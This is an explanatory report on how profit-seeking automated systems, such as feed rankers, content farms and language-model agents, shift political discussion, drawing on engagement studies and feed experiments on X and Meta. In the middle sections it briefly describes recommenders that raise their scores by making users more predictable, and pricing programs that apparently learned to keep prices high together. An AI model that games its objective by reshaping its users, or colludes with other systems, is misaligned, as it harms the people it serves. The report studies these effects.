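# Political side effects of commercially motivated automated agents

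## What are commercially motivated agents, and what counts as a political side effect?

Much of what people read and watch online reaches them through software built to earn money. Ranking systems order the posts in a social media feed so that users stay longer and see more advertisements. Automated auctions fill the advertising slots on news pages. Spam accounts push links to shops and scams, and some websites publish machine-written stories only to earn advertising money. Language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now write sales copy and social media posts with little supervision. Even without a political aim, software designed to attract attention also spreads political messages, and sometimes produces them, because politics holds people's attention.

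A *commercially motivated agent* is an automated system that chooses its own actions to raise engagement, traffic, sales or advertising income. It does not need a mind, so even a short script that reposts whatever is popular qualifies if it selects posts for a commercial purpose. A *political side effect* is a change in political discussion or opinion that these agents cause but that is not part of their goal.

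*Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation by ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, described 128 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka, with a combined audience of 1.6 million. Nearly all of them posted anti-migrant material aimed at the United Kingdom, much of it AI-generated. As far as the investigators could tell, the people running them did it for money.

### Engagement, and how it turns into income

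*Engagement* means the reactions that a platform can measure, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, and watch time. The platform records past reactions and uses them to predict future ones. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, the software gathers a pool of public posts, predicts how a given user will respond to each, and sorts them. Its predictions include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will share it or take a screenshot. Ordering posts by predicted engagement is called *engagement-based ranking*.

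X works in a similar way. In January 2026 PPC Land, a marketing news site, examined the newly released source code of X's feed and listed 15 reactions that the system predicts, including replies, reposts, viewing time, blocks, mutes and reports. The system combines their probabilities into one weighted score. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A holiday photograph with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15. A post about a tax rise, with chances of 3% and 4%, scores 0.43 and appears higher in the feed, although the formula has no term for tax.

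Feeds optimise for more than clicks. For posts from friends and followed pages, Meta lists over 100 prediction models. It also uses surveys that ask users whether a post was "worth your time", and pushes down posts that it predicts to be problematic. Most of the listed predictions, however, are about what the user will do next.

The money comes mainly from advertisers. They choose a campaign goal and pay per impression (one display of the advertisement), per click or per some other action, according to Meta's developer guide *Bidding*. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a stricter option, in which the advertiser pays only for conversions, such as completed sales. A website that shows these advertisements keeps part of the payment. At an assumed rate of $2 per thousand views, a story that a million people open earns its publisher $2,000, even if it is false or angers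 half its readers.

Creators can also earn without a website. Meta's content monetisation programme, which began in October 2024 and is open to a limited number of accounts, pays for videos, photos and text posts based on engagement, views and plays. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that the man who trained page operators in the British case also pointed his students to in-stream advertisements, subscriptions and performance bonuses.

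### Four kinds of agent

Ranking and advertising systems are the largest of these agents, and the platforms that own them collect the income. A feed optimises predicted reactions, while an advertising auction optimises something closer to the commercial value of a slot. Google's auction ranks competing advertisements by bid, campaign goal and a quality score. The platform's software may then choose which users within the advertiser's target audience see the advertisement, and at what price, which is called *ad delivery optimisation*. Engineers set the goals and weights, and the software then makes every individual choice, in Meta's case for more than two billion personal feeds.

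A *spam bot* is usually much cruder. It is an automated account that spreads advertising, clickbait or malware, and some studies call it a "content polluter". Its owner earns money from sales, from stolen passwords, or by selling fake likes and followers to people who want to look popular. Many such bots follow a fixed rule, such as finding a trending word, attaching a link and posting, so the owner has made nearly all the decisions in advance. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups that mix people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) placed such programs on a range from simple if-else rules to models that learn, and from fully managed to fully autonomous. They judged most of the algorithms then at work in such groups to be relatively simple.

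*Content farms* mass-produce pages, posts or videos to earn money from traffic. They are older than generative AI, and for years they paid freelancers a few dollars an article, but software now does much of that work. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that used AI-fabricated stories to draw readers to websites full of advertisements. On its busiest day, 4 May 2026, the network published 3,919 posts. A content farm fits the definition of an agent less neatly than the others do, because a person normally picks the country, the audience and the theme. The software produces the writing and pictures and often finds the topic, while the farm's operator keeps the advertising income.

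Language-model agents have the most freedom. A business gives the model a goal, such as selling a product or gaining followers, or trains it on examples of what customers responded to. The model then chooses the wording and the argument, and the business takes the proceeds. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on language models that compete for audiences, points to clear economic and social incentives to optimise agents this way, and to a lack of comparable constraints when the task is selling or attracting engagement. The paper also predicts that some of these agents will sell to other agents, with one model describing the goods and another buying on a customer's behalf.

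### Two tests for a political side effect

One test is that the agent's objective must not include a political outcome. A feed that scores posts on likely replies passes, but a feed whose engineers added a bonus for one party's posts would fail, however much money it made. An agent can handle political material constantly and still pass, provided it uses the material only to get clicks or sales.

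The other test is that the effect is an *aggregate effect*, meaning that it comes from many agents together and is negligible or absent for any single one. Tsvetkova and colleagues give a general reason to expect such effects: the collective result of many interacting agents can differ greatly from the sum or average of what each one does. In their clearest example, high-frequency trading programs react in similar ways to the same public information, so programs that each trade sensibly for profit can together set off a cascade. These programs worsened the fall in prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, though they did not start it. The researchers also conclude that social network bots with little direct influence on anyone's opinion can still have a strong collective influence through their persistence, position and numbers. Some of the evidence for this comes from computer simulations of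 how beliefs spread, which show what could happen in a network but not how often it does.

The Vietnamese network fits the pattern. Since the start of 2025, its pages had published 355,296 posts, which drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares. The average post drew only about 270.

Other cases fit less well. The most viewed post in the Sri Lankan network reached 8.3 million views, which is not negligible, and the top ten posts together had 45 million. A platform's feed fits poorly for a different reason. Each ranking decision is tiny, and the result depends on thousands of page owners who adapt to the ranking, but one company could change the whole result by altering a few weights. Tsvetkova and colleagues class recommender systems as infrastructure and leave them out of their review. This report includes them because they choose what each person sees, but doing so makes "many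 agents together" a matter of degree.

Economists call this sort of cost an *externality*, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. When a bar plays loud music until two in the morning, the price of its drinks covers the rent, the staff and the beer, but not the upstairs neighbour's lost sleep. Similarly, the advertiser, the website and the platform all agree to an online advertising deal, but its political effects can also affect people who never opened the page. The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees that lost sleep is a cost, whereas a shift of opinion on immigration or taxes will seem a harm to some people and a gain to others. Effects on the tone or accuracy of debate are easier to count as costs.

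One such effect is a change in *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The standard way to measure it is to ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral, and subtract one rating from the other. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 50 points. If a month of angry posts lowers the second rating to 23, the gap grows to 52, though the person's policy views may not have changed. Ideological polarisation is the distance between policy positions. The two can move in opposite directions, as the title of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) indicates.

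Views and likes don't measure either quantity. A post with 100,000 likes may have persuaded nobody, even though it has changed what people are discussing.

### What the operator knows

An agent can have no political objective even when its operator knows a great deal about the politics of its output. It helps to distinguish three degrees of operator awareness.

Some operators do not know about the political side effects of the automated systems they use. Lavigne and colleagues found that companies and public bodies, some of them Canadian, were unknowingly funding the Vietnamese network's fabricated news. They had bought advertising space through Google's systems and other automated exchanges, which placed their advertisements beside the stories.

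Others know and are indifferent. The people behind that network reused one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties, which suggests they did not favor either side. A company can also adopt a milder indifference as policy. After testing various approaches to political posts, Meta announced that it will treat them more like any other content and may recommend them from accounts a user does not follow. It says it does not want to keep people from posts they may find valuable.

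Some operators choose political material because it makes money. In training videos that ISD examined, a Sri Lankan operator taught that political niches have the best chance of going viral quickly, and showed how to use ChatGPT to find trending news and turn it into posts. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) reported on Facebook pages that repeatedly asked Britons whether the country should produce its own fuel, apparently to profit from the angry replies. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described a business in the United States built on near-identical videos attacking Democrats.

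Choosing politics for profit comes close to an *influence operation*, a campaign whose purpose is to change political opinion or behaviour, usually with its sponsor hidden. The two differ in purpose, but both can use deception. The Sri Lankan pages used made-up British addresses and generically British names, much as a covert state campaign might. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or affect political outcomes. The political message was the purpose of both campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026, summarised in Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and Iranian operators placed articles on the US-Iran conflict under the names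 of invented journalists.

A rough test of whether an operator is commercial, rather than a government's propagandist, is whether they would switch to another topic, such as football, if it paid better. The evidence suggests that the Sri Lankan network's operator would. The operator sold courses in how to make money on Facebook, and one of the network's pages had belonged to a Mexican church before it began posting about migrants. ISD also gives weight to some pages' occasional posts in favour of immigration, but these are weaker evidence of motive than the courses, because they were few and the whole network was hostile to the Labour Party.

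Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan of ISD, quoted in Tamil Guardian, warned that commercial disinformation is "no less harmful" for having no ideology behind it. The distinction still matters because the motive behind the output affects what might stop it, and some legal rules also depend on intent.

Political side effects are harder to distinguish from influence operations when a firm sells influence. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian operation whose accounts produced both covert political content and promotional material for ordinary-looking companies, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI judged this mixture consistent with a commercial firm that runs influence campaigns for hire. Such a firm works for money, as a spam bot's owner does, but its client is paying for a political result. Because that result is part of the objective, the work counts as an influence operation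 regardless of what the contractor believes.

Owners with political views are harder to classify. Someone who runs a profitable page may also agree with everything on it, and someone who owns a platform may like what its ranking favours. Outsiders rarely see the instructions or the weights, and the posts alone are often consistent with either a commercial or a political motive. In such cases, anyone investigating can usually establish only that profit would have been a sufficient motive.

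## How can agents that want only clicks or sales change political discussion?

Profit can change political discussion only if some political material pays well and the agents find that out. The process can run in six steps:

1. Some kinds of political content earn more engagement than other content.
2. Each agent discovers this by trial, because it repeats whatever worked before.
3. Agents that face the same audience get the same feedback, so they arrive at similar content without any contact between them.
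4. Agents that hold back earn less, and their owners retune or abandon them.
5. Human writers notice what succeeds and adapt to it.
6. The audience changes in turn, and the agents adjust to the new audience.

Researchers have measured the first step on millions of headlines and posts. The later ones rest more on models, small experiments and single cases.

### Which content earns more

Some of the best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million impressions. In a headline of average length (15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate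 by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average rate of 1.39%, one negative word adds about 320 clicks to the 13,900 that a million impressions bring.

In Upworthy's headlines, negative words increased clicks most for stories about government and the economy. But those stories drew fewer clicks than average to begin with, so an agent that could choose any topic might get more clicks from entertainment. Readers were randomly assigned to headlines, so differences between readers can't explain the effect. However, Upworthy's editors chose the words, and headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways too.

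Mentioning political opponents is associated with a much larger increase in shares than using negative words. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words that referred to the other political side, such as "leftist" or the name of one of its politicians. Each such word was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for a negative word. Words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. The figure for opponent words was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. The news outlet figure is the better guide to commercial agents, since politicians write for committed followers.

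This result is only a correlation. A post that names an opponent often reports something important, and people may share it for the news. One of the most shared posts in the data announced that President Trump had been impeached. Still, words about the other side also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions, so hostility probably accounts for part of the effect.

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, studied moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong. They compared links to low-quality and trustworthy news sites, using 44,529 tweets and more than a million Facebook links. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it did not) were on average 1.86 times as high for low-quality sites. If 20% of responses to trustworthy links contained outrage,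 about 32% of responses to low-quality links would. The comparison is between whole sites, so some of the "misinformation" links may have led to accurate articles.

Their two experiments avoid this problem because they used individually fact-checked headlines. In one, 730 Americans said how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines. They were more willing to share those the researchers had selected to provoke outrage, whether true or false. In the other, 745 people judged accuracy. They could tell true headlines from false ones to some degree, and outrage did not significantly affect this ability. An agent that optimises for shares therefore gains from outrage whether a story is true or false, and inventing a story costs less than reporting one.

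Studies have found different effects of emotional language on clicks and shares. In the Upworthy trials, words expressing anger had no detectable effect on clicks, and words expressing fear or moral judgement reduced them. On Facebook and Twitter, words with both moral and emotional content were associated with about 10% more shares. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking is private, while sharing is public and shows others a person's views. If so, an agent paid for clicks and an agent paid for shares could learn to use different language with the same audience.

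Preferences for positive or negative news also vary by audience. Rathje and colleagues note that the *New York Times* articles readers email most often tend to be positive. According to earlier research reviewed in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, people mostly tweet about happy things, but politically interested readers are more likely to choose cynical and negative news.

### How copying multiplies a small advantage

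Upworthy's editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising ones. They did not need to know why one headline won. Executives at BuzzFeed, another site that specialised in viral articles, reportedly noticed that articles about group identity spread well and began to produce them for particular identities. Software can also find what spreads and produce more of it without anyone reading the results, for example when a company trains a language model on audience approval.

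A calculation with invented numbers shows how copying profitable content can increase the share of political outrage. Suppose that 5% of the agents' posts are political outrage, and that these earn 1.2 times as much per post as the rest. In each round, the agents copy each kind of content in proportion to what it earned. Out of 100 posts, the 5 outraged ones count as 5 × 1.2 = 6, and the other 95 still count as 95. After one round, the share of outrage rises to 6/101, or 5.9%.

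That is a small change, but the odds of outrage (its share divided by the share of everything else) grow by a factor of 1.2 in every round:

odds after *n* rounds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.2ⁿ

The share reaches 25% after ten rounds and 67% after twenty.

If all 1,000 agents post the same mixture, removing one cuts total output by a thousandth and leaves the share of outrage unchanged. If each agent instead starts with only one kind of content, removing one of the 50 that post outrage makes the share after twenty rounds 66.4% instead of 66.9%. The high share of outrage is therefore an aggregate effect in the strict sense, because no single agent accounts for much of it.

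Nothing in the formula favors either party. Suppose the original 5% is divided equally between attacks on party A and attacks on party B, and that attacks on A earn 1.2 times the normal return while attacks on B earn 1.1 times. After twenty rounds, attacks on A make up 46% of all output and attacks on B make up 8%. Swapping the two returns reverses the result. Returns can differ because one party's opponents are more numerous online, click more often, or live in a country where advertisers pay more per view. If political outrage earned only 0.9 times the normal return, perhaps because advertisers avoided it, its share would shrink from 5% to 0.6% over the same twenty rounds.

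Rathje and colleagues found no clear difference between liberal and conservative accounts in how much mentioning the other side increased sharing. If commercial agents get similar results, attacks would multiply on both sides, and debate would become more hostile without shifting left or right.

The weakest assumption is that the return stays at 1.2 however much outrage there is. Readers can tire of outrage, and agents that all post the same thing have to share the same audience. Theorists in evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread in a population, call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a behaviour's success depends on how common it is. If the advantage disappeared once outrage made up 30% of output, outrage's share would stop growing at that point.

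Upworthy's record supports this. Its later headlines drew fewer clicks than its early ones, which Robertson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the style had lost its effect. Positive words also remained slightly more common in its headlines than negative ones, even though they reduced clicks and the site constantly tested headlines. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, and apparently a 2% gain in clicks per negative word was not enough to change that.

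### What competition adds

Restraint can cost a company money, however. Rathje and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Facebook tested a feature to push down posts users had rated "bad for the world". Engagement fell, and Facebook did not adopt the feature.

Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), describe the general process as selection pressure, meaning the forces that determine which behaviours thrive and which disappear. These forces include training and the decisions of developers and users to keep, copy or drop a system. Competition changes behaviour only if agents can change or be replaced. The outcome also depends on the intensity of selection, which is how quickly agents adopt what works for their peers or owners replace the ones that do badly. Both can happen much faster with software than with newspapers.

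Petrol prices are a commercial example from outside politics. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices to competitors, weather and past sales. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to keep prices high together. Such software can do this even if its developers never intended it, because high prices prove profitable.

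Different systems can respond differently to the same pressure. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), summarised by Hammond and colleagues, language models played a repeated game that tested whether they would cooperate, and each new generation could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Groups of Claude models continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. These models are now old, but the experiment suggests that what a developer builds into a model can affect how much competition changes its behaviour.

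Competition may also shrink the losers' audience instead of driving them out. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, modelled a contest in which human creators and generative AI split the traffic on each topic in proportion to how much they produce, adjusted for quality. The AI learns from human work, so its output depends on how much of that work exists. They found that human creators and AI can reach a stable balance. The model does not cover tone, but if news traffic divides in a similar way, a calm news site could survive on a reduced share.

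Hammond and colleagues describe a second kind of risk, which they call network effects, where a system may work as intended locally while contributing to harm globally. Testing a single agent from the copying example would reveal a program that posts slightly more of whatever sold well last time. The agents may also be similar from the start, because many run on the same few language models and share those models' biases. Two content farms can therefore produce similar stories without copying each other.

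When these agents do copy content, errors build up. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, rewrite each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they checked how many factual questions about the original could still be answered correctly from the new version. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less information, but such a chain can still distort the news without anyone intending it.

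### When creators plan ahead

People who write for a ranking system repeat what has worked before, and they can also work out what the system rewards and what their competitors will do. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* describes how journalists have an incentive to write more negative articles if those articles are more likely to reach social media.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse this situation as a game. Each creator makes one piece of content and chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of gaming tricks, *g*. Quality might mean careful fact-checking. Tricks might mean a sensational headline or offensive wording, which attract reactions but make the content worse for the user. In one version of the model, the quantities are:

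- engagement = *q* + *g*
- cost to the creator = *q* + γ*g*, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1
- value to the user = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

Here γ is the cost of a unit of tricks compared with a unit of quality, *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of content with neither tricks nor quality. A user rejects anything with a value below zero, and the platform recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of that item receives a payoff of 1, but every creator bears its own costs.

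The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator could do better by changing only their own. The creators have to randomise, because a competitor could narrowly outdo any fixed choice. Since tricks take less effort than quality to raise engagement, each creator uses as many as the targeted user will tolerate. To add more tricks without losing the user, the creator must also add quality. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, so even a well-researched article gets a clickbait headline.

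Making tricks more expensive can also lower quality, because creators still need tricks to win and have less left to spend on quality. A user with a tolerance of 1 and a baseline value (α) of 0 stays only if there is at least as much quality as trickery. No creator will spend more than 1, the payoff for winning. If tricks are free, that budget buys one unit of quality and allows one unit of tricks. If tricks cost half as much as quality, a unit of each costs 1.5, so the same budget buys only two thirds of a unit of each. With two creators, the average quality that users consume falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

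Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would spend less effort working out how to game it. This result assumes that all users have the same tolerance for tricks. When users fall into many clearly separated groups, a creator can realistically aim at only one, and a small group does not justify much effort. In one such case with *N* groups, the average quality consumed is at most 1/*N* even though tricks take no effort, while ranking directly by quality would give 2/3.

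In this model, if all users have the same tolerance and α is above zero, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations would, because creators add tricks until the content is barely worth the user's time. If tolerance varies, ranking by engagement can leave users better or worse off. With enough different groups of users, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators invest so little.

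The researchers checked the link between quality and tricks against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. Angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, but the correlations were weak (0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). In both feeds, the correlation was stronger for political tweets. The researchers used favourites to measure quality, which is doubtful because a favourite is a form of engagement. The same pattern would appear if people simply liked angry tweets.

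The model does not include politics. Applying it to political discussion means assuming that attacks on opponents work like tricks, in that they raise engagement, cost less than careful reporting, and make the content worse for the person who sees it. The first two assumptions are plausible, but the third is uncertain. Surveys cited by Rathje and colleagues found that people do not want politicians to express hostility to the other party, but a committed supporter may well enjoy a good attack, which would then count as quality for that reader. One would also have to specify which party a message favours, since nothing in the equations favours one party.

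### When the audience changes too

Agents adapt to their audience, but rewards also affect how users behave. McLoughlin and colleagues cite research in which posts that expressed outrage received more likes and shares, so the people who wrote them learned to express more outrage.

Users can also influence each other through a ranking. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), using lists of ten news articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. They first measured how 432 Americans behaved when the order was random. In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists whose order changed as each visitor clicked. One version showed everybody the same list and counted only clicks. The other kept separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing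 readers, and gave an article 101 times as much credit when a reader would have liked or shared it as when they only clicked.

In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, while clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%. Participants in the centre did not change. The first experiment suggests why. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. Their favourites therefore climbed the list, where milder readers on the same side found them near the top. The experiment measured what people chose to read, so it cannot say whether anyone's opinion moved. (Field experiments on real feeds have tested that more directly.)

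A learning system can perform better because its audience changes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a program rewarded for predicting clicks can improve either because its predictions get better or because its users become easier to predict. They call any change that a learning system causes in its own input *auto-induced distributional shift*. For a news recommender, that input is its users. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, so that the audience becomes more extreme although no individual has changed. Repeated exposure may also change what a given reader is interested in. Click figures look the same in both cases.

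They then simulated a news recommender in which both effects could occur. Each program learned only to predict the next click and did not plan ahead. In some runs, 20 programs learned side by side, and at regular intervals the software replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. With this selection, predictions improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. A program whose users had become predictable scored well and was kept, although it had not been trained to change them. The owner of a content network who keeps the best-performing pages and closes the rest selects in a similar way.

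Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result shows how selection can speed it up but not that real readers change in this way. As a remedy, they also tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the audience so that none could benefit for long from a change it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

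## What do feed-ranking algorithms do to political content and opinion?

Researchers have tested feed ranking on real people more thoroughly than any other commercially motivated agent. Much of this work took place on Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, because its users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, and most studies use it as the baseline.

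### How a post reaches the top

X has also published much of its ranking code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, half from accounts the user follows and half from other accounts it predicts will interest them. A quick model discards the weaker candidates. A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post. The software combines these probabilities into a weighted score, as in the earlier example of the holiday photograph and the tax rise.

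In 2023 X's feed-ranking algorithm scored a post by multiplying the chance of each response by a weight and adding the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. In an invented example, an attack on a politician has a 3% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 4% of a reply, so it scores 0.015 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.565. A recipe with chances of 10%, 5% and 1% scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.235, although far more people would like it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5. If the other weights stayed the same, the attack would score 0.225 and the recipe 0.15, so the attack's lead would shrink from 2.4 times to 1.5 times. Changing a single weight can therefore alter how much political content people see.

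A high reply weight can help posts that link to credible sources as well as quarrels. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of reflection because writing one takes more effort than clicking a button, though an angry reply takes effort too. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 46% of the engagement for posts linking to credible sources and 33% for posts linking to low-credibility ones.

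Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how posts move through the code that X released in 2025. That version drops any post older than 48 hours before scoring. By default, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. It adds advertisements in the last step. But Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the working code relies on something X did not release, including the prediction models. The released code shows which reactions X predicted, but all 30 ranking weights default to zero and X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers could not tell how much each reaction counted toward a post's score.

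### Which political posts gain

Researchers have to compare feeds to find out what a ranking system favours in practice. Twitter created the largest such comparison when it introduced ranking in 2016 and kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues, who worked at or with the company, compared this group with users of the ranked feed between April and August 2020. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. An amplification of 0% means a party's tweets reached the same share of people in both groups, and 100% means ranking doubled their reach.

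Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour).

Yet individual politicians on the right had no detectable advantage over those on the left. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences, so a party's reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap as well as how large each one is. Suppose two members of a party each reach the same 100 people, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. If they gain the same 100 new people, the party's reach goes from 100 to 200. If they gain different people, it goes to 300.

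Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from the ranking than moderate parties in the same country. Among US news outlets, the ranking favoured partisan sources over centrist ones and, by one set of bias ratings, the right very slightly over the left. The pattern was somewhat different with a second set of ratings.

The experiment probably underestimated the differences between the two groups, because people on the chronological feed still saw tweets that their friends had found through ranking and passed on. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system being tested kept changing. Huszár and colleagues showed that ranking favoured the mainstream right, but they could not show why it did.

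Measuring reach also reveals little about tone. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten in their ranked feed, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order. Because both sets came from the same person's account, differences in whom people chose to follow could not explain the results.

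Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Political tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological one. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

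Users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Ranking for engagement had picked political tweets that people reacted to but would rather not have seen.

When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the survey had them read tweets that most people would scroll past.

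There is some evidence that personalised ranking shows people more content from their own political side. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left participants who already followed them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) later found a different pattern on X. Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts there from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o operated each account according to one of 14 invented personalities, deciding which posts to like and whom to follow. Every account used both feeds.

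Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and about 18.4% of the ranked feed, a relative increase of 23.3%. The share of left-leaning posts did not increase. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the ranked feed, though they made up only about one post in twenty.

Right-leaning posts increased by about the same amount whether the account's personality leaned left or right. Left-leaning posts became 17% rarer for right-leaning accounts and did not increase for left-leaning ones. Toxic posts increased by 80% for left-leaning accounts and did not change significantly for right-leaning ones. A system that only matched people with their own views would not produce this pattern.

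These accounts were new, run by software, and active during a few very political weeks. Their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five. They had also picked their first accounts to follow from X's own page of suggestions, so X influenced even their chronological feeds.

### What happened when Meta switched ranking off

None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. The best-known test of whether feed ranking changes opinions was part of a series of experiments by Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one.

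According to a 2023 summary of the experiment by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed substantially. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, while uncivil posts became rarer on Facebook. So in 2020 Meta's ranking was giving people less politics than a chronological feed would have. Entertainment and family photographs also get reactions, so a feed built for engagement does not necessarily promote politics.

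Researchers followed people for up to three months and found no measurable change in their political attitudes or affective polarisation. Two related experiments, summarised in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, had the same outcome. One cut the number of reshared posts in people's feeds, and the other cut posts from sources that shared their politics. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing the feed.

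This doesn't prove that ranking has no effect on opinion. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For example, more untrustworthy news could make people more hostile while fewer insults make them less so. Every participant had also already been using the ranked feed, perhaps for years. Later experiments addressed each of these problems.

### Moving only the hostile posts

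*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that changed the ranking of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed alone. The experiment did not need X's permission because its 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed, sent it to a language model for scoring, and showed the posts in a new order about three seconds later.

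The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to working across party lines. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days with feeds unchanged, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week.

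| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
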